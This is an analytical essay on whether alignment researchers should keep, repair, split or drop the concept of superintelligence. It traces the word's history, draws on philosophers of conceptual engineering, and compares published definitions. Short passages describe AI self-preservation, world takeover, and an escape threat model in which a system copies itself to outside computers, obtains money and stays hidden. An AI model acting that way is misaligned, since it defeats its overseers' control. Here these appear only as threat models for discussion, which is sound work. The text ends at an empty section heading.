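# Should Alignment Research Repair or Discard the Concept of Superintelligence?

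## Where the term came from and what it is used for

Superintelligence means intelligence far beyond the human level, and people now almost always use the word for AI systems. It is central to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, because several of the field's best-known arguments concern systems that nobody could control once they existed. Some companies aim to build superintelligence and campaigners want to ban it, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. Some people who write about alignment want to fix its meaning, and others would rather stop using it.

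Suppose two researchers test the same AI system. Both find that it proves theorems no mathematician has managed to prove, writes better software than any engineer they know, and often miscounts the chairs in a photograph. One concludes that the system is superintelligent, and the other says it isn't. More testing probably wouldn't help, because they already agree on every test result and disagree only about how to apply the word "superintelligent".

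This disagreement could have legal consequences, unlike many of its kind, such as how high a hill must be to count as a mountain. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It was issued by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Under such a law, whether the system's developer had committed an offence would depend on the answer to the question that divides the two researchers.

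News readers already encounter conflicting definitions of superintelligence. In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper on economic policy for a world with superintelligence. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, defined the word as AI that can outperform the smartest humans. In the trade press, *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* defined it as AI that outperforms the collective brilliance of humanity, which is a much higher bar. Some coverage also confuses superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) combined the two terms as "artificial general superintelligence (AGI)".

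### History of the word

Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, traced the term through the Oxford English Dictionary back to 1822, when it referred to God. From 1839 it could also mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and by about 1876 it had its modern sense of unusually great intellectual power, which a human could have. The earliest use that Nerlich found in English-language news is in a 1977 article about *Michaelmas*, Algis Budrys's novel about a newsman who controls world events with the help of a self-aware AI.

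By then the idea of a machine far cleverer than people had been in the research literature for over a decade, under another name. The British statistician I. J. Good called it an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which began with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells work together as a step towards designing it. He thought ultraintelligent machines would then design all later machines, on principles he did not try to guess. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion", a phrase still in use.

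Good was hopeful about the machine, at least in his opening line. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was much less hopeful when he spoke at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted that the technology to create "superhuman intelligence" would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the older word and the newer idea together in an academic paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and left open what it would run on and whether it would be conscious. Most of the paper is a forecast. Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, starting from hardware. A brain has about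 10¹¹ neurons with some 5,000 synapses each. If signals cross each synapse about a hundred times a second and carry five bits apiece, the brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, scaling up from the retina, had arrived at a figure a thousand times lower. Bostrom then applied Moore's law, which he took to mean that processor speed doubles every twelve to eighteen months, and got dates between 2004 and 2024 for a supercomputer able to match a brain. He treated superintelligence as the stage after human-level AI, and went on to ask how quickly it would follow.

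Bostrom was writing both for a journal and for transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In August 1998, he posted nearly the same definition to one of their mailing lists, the Extropians list (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*). He added that people sometimes distinguish weak from strong superintelligence, so proposals to subdivide the concept are about as old as its academic use.

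Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* brought the word to general readers in 2014. He argued that superintelligence would probably follow soon after human-level AI, that it would be very hard to control, and that it might take over the world to achieve its goals. He also argued that almost any goal would give such a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, mentions that he liked to draw a comparison with people and gorillas, one of which dominates the planet while the other is close to extinction.

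The timing suggests that Bostrom's book helped spread the term. Nerlich found that the word's frequency in Google's collection of scanned books was flat until about 2014 and then rose steeply. News coverage also first picked up in about 2014, then rose sharply around 2022, a rise she attributes to the release of ChatGPT. Such counts are a rough guide to who was talking about what. Google searches jumped most in 2020, when a film called *Superintelligence* appeared, though even then most of the related searches Google listed were about Bostrom's book.

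Companies took up the word next. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used it for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Sutskever left a year later to co-found Safe Superintelligence Inc., which describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg promised superintelligence that would empower everyone. By the end of 2026, the word had reached Congress. Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted lawmakers to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

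### The word, the concept and the systems

Arguments about whether to keep "superintelligence" can easily confuse the word, the concept, and the AI systems that fall under the concept, if any do. The concept is the standard a speaker uses to decide what the word covers. Bostrom's concept, for example, excludes the scientific community. He granted that the community can do things no single person can, but he denied that it is an intellect and pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

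A person can keep or drop the word, the concept or the systems without touching the other two. Writers who applied the word to God in 1822 had the word without the modern concept. Good had something close to the concept but used a different word. The US executive branch now has a new word for an old concept, since the order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" for the same systems. People who sign the Future of Life Institute's petition need both the word and the concept to say which systems they want to do without.

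Even if a critic showed that the concept of superintelligence is hopelessly muddled, it would not follow that the systems people had in mind are safe, just as a muddled concept of poison would not make arsenic safe to eat. Excellent evidence that AI systems will soon be able to do terrible damage also would not show that "superintelligence" is a good word for them. A researcher who thinks that marketing has ruined the word can stop using it and still worry about the same machines.

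### Four jobs

People use the term for at least four jobs, and a definition that suits one may be useless for another.

One use of the term is to describe a level of ability. OpenAI used it this way in 2023 when it placed superintelligence above AGI. So does Safe Superintelligence Inc., whose entire product plan depends on someone eventually being able to say that superintelligence has been built. An alternative for this purpose is a capability evaluation, which tests what a particular AI system can do. For example, an evaluator might give a system software with a hidden flaw and record whether it can find and exploit the flaw. The result is narrow, but two evaluators can check each other's work. Calling a system "superintelligent" is a judgment about its abilities taken together, so it depends on a view about which abilities count and how to combine them.

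The term also supplies a premise in arguments about catastrophe. Giella quotes a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Wang goes directly from how capable the system is to what people could no longer do about it. Researchers who want to see the steps in between write a threat model, which describes how a harm could come about and what abilities each step requires. For an AI system that escapes its developer's control, the steps might include copying itself to outside computers, earning or stealing money to pay for them, and staying hidden while it does so. An argument that starts from superintelligence seems to assume all of these abilities at once. Whether that assumption is justified is one of the main points in dispute between people who want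 to keep the concept and people who don't.

Policy documents use the term for something to prepare for or a limit to enforce. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) treats superintelligence as coming, says that "incremental policy updates won't be enough", and proposes, among other measures, a national wealth fund that would pay citizens directly. The Future of Life Institute's petition says that developers must not build superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that they can do so safely, and strong public support.

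OpenAI's 2023 proposal is more instructive here because it gave some detail on how a limit might work. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and restrict the most advanced projects. They also wanted companies to remain free to develop less capable models without licences or audits, so the choice of threshold would be very important. They suggested basing it on capability or on resources such as computing power, and thought that tracking computing power and energy use could help a great deal. Although the proposal's title contains the word "superintelligence", the inspectors' work would have included measuring electricity use.

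Finally, people use the word to rally others. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the petition, lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry. There are probably few other sentences about technology policy that all five would sign. The petition explains superintelligence in a note on the context, but the sentence calling for the ban doesn't define it. That may have made signing easier, since people who would disagree about where to draw the line can still agree that there should be one. Companies also use the word to rally people. Zuckerberg's letter presents a choice between superintelligence as a tool for personal empowerment and superintelligence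 as a force for replacing large parts of society, and puts Meta on the side of empowerment.

A loose definition of superintelligence can help a petition gather signatures, but it would be a serious fault in a criminal statute. An exact threshold would suit an inspector, but it might exclude the system that a threat model is about if that system were dangerous for reasons the threshold did not measure.

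### The options

Alignment researchers can do one of four things with the concept. They can keep it as it is and rely on context to make the meaning clear, as people do with "mountain". They can repair it by agreeing on a better standard for applying the word, for instance by always stating whom the system must outperform and at what. They can split it into several separately named concepts, as the members of Bostrom's mailing list did when they spoke of weak and strong superintelligence. Or they can abandon it and talk directly about particular abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help.

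Different groups could make different choices. Campaigners could keep using the word after the people who test AI systems had given it up, and lawmakers could write a statute about superintelligence without using the word. People's choices also don't reveal how dangerous they think AI is. A researcher who expects catastrophe might want to abandon the word because it encourages people to wait for an unmistakable, godlike machine while less impressive systems do the damage. A sceptic might be happy to keep it as a clear name for something they think nobody will build.

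## How philosophers judge whether a concept is worth keeping

Choosing whether to keep, repair, split or abandon a concept requires a way to tell good concepts from bad ones. Philosophers call the work of assessing and improving concepts "conceptual engineering". A conceptual engineer asks what people should mean by "marriage", for example, and not only what they do mean by it. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) gives nearly the same four options for any defective concept, but lists replacement instead of splitting, which is one form of replacement.

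### Carnap's four requirements

Much of this work goes back to Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher of science. He called replacing a somewhat unclear concept with a clearer and more exact one "explication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the mathematician Karl Menger, who had defined dimension exactly, partly influenced his view of the method.

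When Carnap set out to explicate probability, he found scholars arguing over whose definition was right. He thought that if the original concept is vague, there is no fact about which exact concept truly matches it, so people can only ask whether one replacement is more satisfactory than another. He also noticed that some scholars used "probability" for how strongly the evidence supports a claim, while others used it for how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept covered both, so he gave each its own name. "Superintelligence" may also refer to two different things in news reports, some of which set the bar at the smartest humans and others at all of humanity combined.

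Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, quotes Carnap's four requirements for a satisfactory replacement for a concept. The first is similarity, which means that people should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, although Carnap allowed considerable differences. In his example, the pre-scientific word "fish" covered roughly everything that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called "piscis" to distinguish the two. They accepted a concept less similar to the old one because the animals it covers have much more in common, so a zoologist who learns something about one can expect it to hold for many others.

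The second requirement is exactness, meaning that the rules for using the new concept must be exact enough to connect it with other scientific concepts. The third is fruitfulness, which Carnap described as being "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", such as scientific laws. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers (2020) counts a concept as fruitful if it figures in many interesting, useful and explanatory theses. The last requirement is simplicity, which Carnap treated as a tie-breaker between concepts that do about equally well on the other three.

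The replacement of warmth by temperature illustrates both exactness and fruitfulness. Carnap distinguished concepts that sort things into classes ("warm"), concepts that compare things ("warmer") and concepts that assign numbers ("temperature"). Numerical concepts are usually the most fruitful. The pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises in proportion to its absolute temperature, and there is no comparable law about how warm the gas feels. Temperature also sometimes differs from felt warmth. The same room feels warm to someone who has come in from the snow and cool to someone who has just left a sauna, but a thermometer reads the same for both.

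A concept defined by numbers may still not be fruitful, however. Carnap mentioned psychologists who defined a quantity by describing a test exactly, hoping to find laws that connected the scores with other things. They found none and dropped the concept. Similarly, someone who defined superintelligence as a score above 95% on a particular set of tests would meet the requirement of exactness but would still have to show that the score predicted anything.

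### Changing the subject

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. Suppose someone is puzzled about whether people ever act freely, and a philosopher offers an exact new definition of "free" under which they obviously do. The definition doesn't solve the puzzle, because the puzzle was about the old concept. The objection also applies to superintelligence. If people fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, learning that engineers can control every system above a certain test score would not reassure them unless the score is related to what they fear.

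Herman Cappelen, a philosopher who has written books on both repairing and abandoning concepts, replies that people can change what a word covers and still be talking about the same subject. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, illustrate his view with the word "war". If philosophers persuaded everyone to count some cyberattacks as acts of war, people would still be talking about war, as long as the change stayed within what Cappelen calls the "limits of revision". Sarah Sawyer, who disagrees with Cappelen about how to explain this, makes a similar point about fish. When people stopped counting whales as fish, they seemed to have discovered something about fish, and they went on talking about the same topic.

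Cappelen has no account of what a topic is, so although his reply makes it plausible that some revisions keep the topic, it doesn't help much in working out which ones do. Extreme cases are easy to judge. As Burgess and colleagues point out, someone who revises the concept of a cow until it is the concept of a fox hasn't improved it and has only started talking about foxes. Proposals to redefine superintelligence are rarely that extreme, so they are harder to judge.

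Other philosophers identify a concept by its function, which gives them more to judge by. Sally Haslanger asks what people want the concepts of race and gender for, and revises them to serve that purpose better. She proposed, for instance, defining women partly by their subordination, so that the concept would draw attention to an injustice and help people fight it. Barkved (2022), in *All words are equal, but some words are more equal than others*, notes the odd consequence that if feminism succeeded, there would be no women left. Although this looks like a clear case of changing the subject, Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, argues that the functional role of certain social concepts can sometimes justify calling a revision an improvement of the old concept rather than a replacement.

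The argument is most convincing when people agree on what a concept is for. The concept of marriage is used to decide who can inherit, among other things, and extending it to same-sex couples preserves that use. "Superintelligence" has at least four purposes, so a new definition could serve some and not others. Defining it by the computing power used in training might suit the inspectors that OpenAI proposed in 2023, but researchers who use the word to describe how capable a system is would need another one.

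Chalmers has a blunter answer to Strawson. People who are willing to use a new word can admit that they have changed the subject and say that the new one is interesting too. He distinguishes re-engineering, which fixes or replaces an existing concept, from "de novo" engineering, which builds one from scratch. He complains that philosophers have paid too little attention to the second, even though bridge engineers build new bridges as well as repair old ones. He also thinks we can often keep both the old concept and the new one. Even if a revised concept of woman were better for pursuing social justice, doctors might still need the biological one.

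Chalmers thinks it makes little difference for theoretical purposes whether a new concept comes with a new word. In practice it can matter a lot. Old words have prestige and established roles, which is why campaigners for same-sex couples had reason to want "marriage" and not just "civil union". New words avoid confusion between meanings, but it is hard to get people to use them. A precise new term for the AI systems that worry people would lack the public support "superintelligence" already has, such as the signatures on the Future of Life Institute's petition.

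### When to drop a concept

Chalmers accepts that some concepts are so inconsistent, imprecise or immoral that people would be better off without them, but he thinks such concepts are fairly rare. The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks the concept of a concept is one of them. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), he argued that psychologists should stop using the word "concept".

Machery uses "concept" to mean roughly the knowledge a person draws on by default when thinking about something. He argues that this knowledge comes in three kinds. A person's knowledge of dogs might include a prototype (what dogs are typically like), exemplars (memories of particular dogs) and a theory of why dogs are as they are. He thinks these have little in common and that people often use them in different mental processes. One piece of evidence is a study in which many participants accepted both that in a sense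 whales are fish and that in a sense they are not. Across such pairs of sentences, the share of participants who accepted both ranged from 20% to 80%. Machery suggests that people consulted a theory for one sentence and a prototype for the other, though he grants that there are other explanations.

Machery's rule for dropping a scientific term has two steps. First, scientists ask whether the term picks out a natural kind, a class whose members share enough for many causal generalisations to hold of them. If it doesn't, there is a presumption against the term, and they then drop it unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the drawbacks. He thinks "concept" fails because it encourages psychologists to look for things that all concepts have in common, which wastes their time if there are none. He admits that doing without the word would be awkward, and uses it constantly himself, but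 suggests "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition" for when psychologists need to talk about all three kinds together.

Machery does not claim that concepts don't exist, and he thinks such arguments get stuck in disputes about how words refer. A critic of "superintelligence" could follow him by arguing that the systems the word covers have too little in common for it to be worth using, without having to show that there could never be a superintelligence.

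Two replies to Machery mostly dispute his verdict on "concept" and give little reason to reject the rule itself. Weiskopf (2020), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, argues that the evidence supports pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of concept, rather than elimination. Löhr, in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, argues that Machery gets his result by assuming that concepts are bodies of information that stay the same across contexts. The replies do show that variety under a word isn't enough reason to discard it. Doctors, for example, still find "cancer" useful, although it covers diseases with different causes and treatments.

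Cappelen's case against "democracy" depends less on science. He argues that the word is defective because people use it to mean very different things and have no prospect of agreeing, and that more specific language would easily do better. People could ask whether a government rigs elections or jails its critics, and answer without settling what "democracy" means. Cappelen stresses that he is criticizing the word and does not oppose elections.

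*Keep using “democracy” in political theory* (2025) challenges his arguments as they apply to academic theorists. A political scientist who wants to know whether democracies rarely go to war with one another needs some general term, and a list of specific abuses can't replace that term unless someone says how to combine them. So the case for abandoning a word depends partly on whether people can use the substitutes to state the generalisations they need, and partly on whether those generalisations are true.

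The history of science has examples of both abandonment and repair. As *Conceptual Corruption* (2022) recounts, eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought was present in everything combustible and escaped during burning. Once the theory had failed, the word had little use except to say that phlogiston doesn't exist. Even that statement makes sense only to people who still have the concept, so abandoning a concept can't mean forgetting it. Astronomers, by contrast, kept the word "planet" and changed its definition. The definition that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006 excluded Pluto, but nobody took the change to mean that planets don't exist.

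Chemists had introduced phlogiston to explain burning, and nothing did what phlogiston was supposed to do. Jupiter and Mars, by contrast, could be studied wherever astronomers drew the boundary of "planet". Superintelligence is not quite like either. Most people use the word for something they expect or fear in the future, so a lack of present examples would not be the same kind of failure. "Flying machine" was a good term before anyone had built one. It would be worse for the concept if there turned out to be no such thing as general intelligence for a machine to have more of.

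### Two precedents in AI

At least two papers have applied these methods to the vocabulary of AI. Chen uses Carnap's requirements to compare six definitions of intelligence, looking for one on which "more intelligent" means the same thing for people and machines. The six are performance on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting accurately. Chen gives no numerical scores, but rules out any definition that does very badly on even one requirement.

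Chen also adapts the requirements for comparing people with machines. A definition is less exact if one of its words means something different for each, as "memory" does, since nobody can install more memory in a person. For fruitfulness, Chen asks whether researchers can afford to run the test and whether higher scores go with better performance in similar situations outside it.

The IQ definition, for example, does well on exactness, at least until someone designs a separate IQ test for machines and the same score starts to mean two things. It does poorly on similarity, because it leaves out infants and everyone else who can't take the test, and because IQ scores have risen between generations by more than many scholars believe intelligence has. The definition has been very fruitful for humans, but Chen doubts that this carries over to AI. A system built specifically to solve IQ problems,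 or trained on material that resembles the test, may score well without being able to do much else. Chen also objects that the definition isn't simple, because a single score hides a complicated weighting of many subtests.

Chen ends up defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. The winning definition is Chen's own proposal, and "benefit" is imprecise. People who use Carnap's requirements have to state their reasons for preferring a definition, but two careful people could still disagree.

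In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from Haslanger's question to work out what counts as AI safety research. They distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that guides their decisions. Many researchers say that AI safety is about preventing harm from AI. In practice, some of them reserve the name for work on catastrophes caused by future systems, or for work that uses safety engineering methods, and treat research on bias or privacy as marginal.

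Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the concept of AI safety to serve two purposes. It should explain what the central examples of AI safety research have in common, and using it should help reduce harm from AI. The first purpose helps ensure that a definition doesn't change the subject, though they allow for some surprises about what belongs in the field. They conclude that the broad definition serves both purposes best, and that researchers who study social harms should have a place in political discussions of AI safety alongside those who study catastrophe.

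Their second purpose leaves room for disagreement about the definition. A researcher who thinks that catastrophe is by far the greatest danger could agree that the concept should help reduce harm, but argue for the narrow definition because a broad one would spread money and attention too thinly. That disagreement is about the effects of research funding, so work on the concept won't settle it. The distinction between what people say and what guides their decisions is easier to apply to superintelligence. A company might define superintelligence as a system that outperforms all of humanity, then announce that it had built one after its system beat a few experts.

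### Five questions for a definition

Carnap's four requirements don't address the risk that a person may understand a term's exact definition and still draw conclusions from what the word suggests. Someone who calls a whale a fish may expect it to have gills. Someone who hears that a system is superintelligent may assume that it is good at manipulating people, even if its developer used the word only because of the system's results in mathematics and programming.

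Five questions therefore apply to any definition of superintelligence and to any proposed replacement for the term. How much each question matters depends on what the term is used for. Simplicity, for instance, matters more in public debate than in a laboratory.

- Precision: does the definition settle which systems count, so that two people with the same test results would agree? This is Carnap's exactness.
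- Continuity: would people who adopted it still be talking about what earlier writers hoped for or feared? This covers Carnap's similarity and Strawson's worry about changing the subject.
- Fruitfulness: does it help people make true generalisations, predictions and good decisions?
- Simplicity: is it as simple as the other demands allow?
- False inferences: does the term lead people to believe things about a system that neither the definition nor the evidence supports?

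## Definitions that compare a system with humans

Under most definitions of superintelligence, a system is superintelligent if it outperforms a specified person or group by a large enough margin on enough tasks. Researchers can use such a definition without saying what intelligence is, just as a spectator can see which of two runners is faster without knowing any physiology.

Testing a system against such a definition requires specifying four things: whom or what the system must outperform, in which domains, in how many of those domains, and by what margin. The best-known definitions differ on these, and most leave at least one unspecified.

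### Six definitions

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is very strict, because falling short in one activity disqualifies a machine. If telling jokes is an intellectual activity, a machine that transforms physics but tells jokes only as well as a good comedian isn't ultraintelligent. Yet the intelligence explosion that Good predicted depends on only one activity, designing machines, and a machine could be far better than people at that without being good at jokes.

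Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, which he also called superintelligence, is far more intelligent still. He suggested that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person "is beyond a mouse". He listed no domains because he assumed, for the sake of argument, that all systems can be compared on a single scale of intelligence.

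Bostrom's 2014 book describes a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". In 1998, Bostrom compared it with the best human brains. The later wording refers to humans, not the best humans in particular, so a system far better than typical people but no better than the best ones might qualify. "Virtually all" allows a few weaknesses, and "of interest" excludes domains that nobody cares about, although the definition doesn't specify whose interest counts.

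*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes rating AI systems by their level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. At the top level, "Superhuman", a system "outperforms 100% of humans". A general system at that level is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which can do "a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match". Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. A rating depends on how well the system does on most tasks, so even an ASI could be worse than people at some.

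In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares AI systems with humans who have a fixed amount of time. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. For example, a one-second AGI has to be good at recognising objects in images, a one-hour AGI at diagnosing patients and sitting exams, and a one-month AGI at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. For superhuman systems, Ngo adds the number of people, so a (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform everyone alive working together for a year.

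Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also compare the system with a group. They describe their ASI as similar to the top level of the grid, which two of them had also worked on, except that it must beat large groups of experts and not just individuals. Their abstract gives the intuitive idea of a system more capable than "large organizations of humans". Their fuller characterisation starts with "superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks", which could mean abilities greater than any one person's, but then sets the higher standard of "large human-expert collectives". In a footnote, they define this standard as the best that a well-coordinated group from the whole human population could achieve, whether one brilliant person or a team of the ideal size does the work.

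They add numbers "to give this a bit more flavor". An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should take much less time, perhaps a tenth as long. Yet they also allow that a system that only matches human experts, but does so across a broad range of tasks, would arguably be a form of artificial superintelligence too. A rough definition is enough for their main purpose, which is to discuss how AI might progress beyond the human level, but a court would need to know which threshold applied.

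| Definition | Comparator | Domains | How many | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | The cleverest person | Intellectual activities | All | "Far" |
| Chalmers's AI++ | The most intelligent human | No list, only overall intelligence | Does not apply | As far as from mouse to human |
| Bostrom (2014) | Humans, without saying which | Domains "of interest" | Virtually all | "Greatly" |
| Morris and colleagues | Every human with the skill | Non-physical tasks, with no fixed list | Most, with no fixed share | Any |
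| Ngo | Eight billion people working together for a year | Cognitive tasks | Most | Any |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Tasks and domains of human activity | Virtually all | Reliably better and about ten times faster |

### Whom the system must beat

Even "better than any human" can mean either that no individual outperforms the system across many domains or that the system beats the best person in each one. Suppose a system ranks second in the world in each of ten domains, behind a different person each time. It beats each of those people in nine of the ten domains, but it isn't the best in any. Ngo drew this distinction when he predicted in 2023 that AI would beat any human at writing practical plans by the end of 2025. He meant that no individual would do better across many domains, not that AI would beat the best planner in each. To reach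 the top level of the grid, a system must meet the harder standard on most tasks, outperforming everyone at each of them.

A definition must also specify the period the humans come from and the tools they have, because better technology raises human performance over time. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could in principle match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the task, so they limit people to the technology of 2010. Chalmers had a similar concern about people improving their brains with implants, and set the human baseline at the standards of his own time. Morris and colleagues leave the choice of tools open and suggest that it may depend on the task. For instance, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

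Genewein and colleagues considered avoiding these choices by measuring whether people still add anything to a system's performance. On this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs about as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They rejected the idea partly because it might set the bar much higher, since people who use AI as a tool could keep contributing for a long time. They also worried that readers would conclude people had become obsolete, even though people would still need to direct the system's work towards things they find worthwhile.

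The larger comparators are defined exactly, but nobody can observe them. A tester can invite the world's best chess player to a match, but can't send tens of thousands of experts back to 2010 for ten years. Two testers with the same results for the AI system could still disagree about what the experts would have achieved, so the exact definition adds little precision. The larger comparators may help more with continuity, because many of the hopes and fears about superintelligence concern what it could do to whole societies. A system that could outperform a research field is more relevant to those than one that could outperform a professor.

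### Which domains, and how many

Morris and colleagues say their grid doesn't settle which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. They mention 90% as a threshold a benchmark might use, but hesitate to adopt one. They expect the right share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people also perform unevenly across tasks and we still call them generally intelligent.

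A percentage threshold can't be applied without a way to count domains. Suppose a tester lists ten domains and calls a system superintelligent if it beats the best humans in at least 90% of them. The system wins in nine, including mathematics and law, and loses in visual perception, so it just passes. A colleague objects that visual perception is four domains: counting objects, reading diagrams, judging distances and recognising faces. The system loses in all four, so it now wins in nine of 13, or 69%, and fails, although nobody has changed the system or learned anything new about it.

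A developer could use the same method to raise the score. If the system won in algebra, geometry, probability and number theory, splitting mathematics into those four fields would give it 12 wins out of 13, or 92%. With both splits, the score would be 12 out of 16, or 75%.

Replacing 90% with "most" helps only up to a point. Nine out of 13 is still most, but if the colleague divided visual perception into ten domains, the system would have nine wins out of 19 and fail again. Splitting a domain the system has already lost doesn't affect the result under Good's requirement of "all", since one loss is enough to fail. But splitting a domain it has won can reveal a loss inside it. A system might be better than the best lawyers on average and worse than them at cross-examining nervous witnesses. As the list gets finer, "all" gets harder to satisfy, until some odd, minor task disqualifies every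 system.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replaced the grid's two columns with five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to treating generality as something a system either has or lacks, and based their levels on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Five levels describe a partly general system better than two do, but assigning a level still requires counting tasks, so dividing the tasks differently could change a system's level.

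AI researchers could agree in advance on a list of abilities to test, much as the organisers of a decathlon fix its ten events. This would make a definition precise, but they would need a reason for choosing one list over another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the grid, offers a framework that starts from human cognition. That is a sensible way to find out whether a machine can do what people can. It is less suitable for superintelligence, because the list would leave out anything that people can't do at all. For example, Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might talk to animals or decode thoughts from brain signals.

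### By how much

Comparing people with mice isn't much more precise than saying "far" or "greatly". Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some measure of intelligence and the cleverest human scores 100. An AI++ must score 199 if distance means the difference between scores, but 10,000 if it means the ratio. Chalmers recognised that his argument for an intelligence explosion might succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He suggested that one could define AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, as long as a system at that level could reasonably be called superintelligent.

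In some domains, no system can do better than the best humans. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so even a perfect player can't beat a careful child. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) allows for this by requiring that, in every cognitive domain, a system be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. Good's definition has no such exception, so his ultraintelligent machine is impossible if noughts and crosses counts as an intellectual activity.

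The top level of the grid has the opposite problem, because it requires no margin. A system that performed slightly better than the best human on most tasks would count as an ASI, even if people could barely tell the difference.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) quantifies the margin by which a system outperforms humans. Testers group tasks into families and give the same tasks to the AI system and a panel of human experts. For each family they calculate m = (a − h) / (s / √k), where a and h are the average scores of the AI system and the humans, k is the number of tasks, and s is how much the gap between their scores varies from task to task. The system wins the family if m reaches a threshold such as 2. To reach the highest level, superintelligence, it must win every family and be improving itself at an increasing rate.

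The formula mostly measures how sure the testers can be that the system is ahead. Suppose it leads by an average of one point out of a hundred, and the gap has a standard deviation of ten points across tasks. With 100 tasks, m is 1 and the system fails. With 400 tasks, m is 2 and it passes, although its lead is still one point. Statistical significance helps testers avoid mistaking luck for ability, but it doesn't show whether a system is far better than people or only slightly better.

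Ngo and Genewein et al. rely less on a separate margin because the groups they compare a system with already provide some of it. A system that only just beats ten thousand experts is presumably well ahead of any one of them, at least at tasks where extra people help. At tasks where they don't, such as recalling a fact, beating the group may be little harder than beating its best member.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

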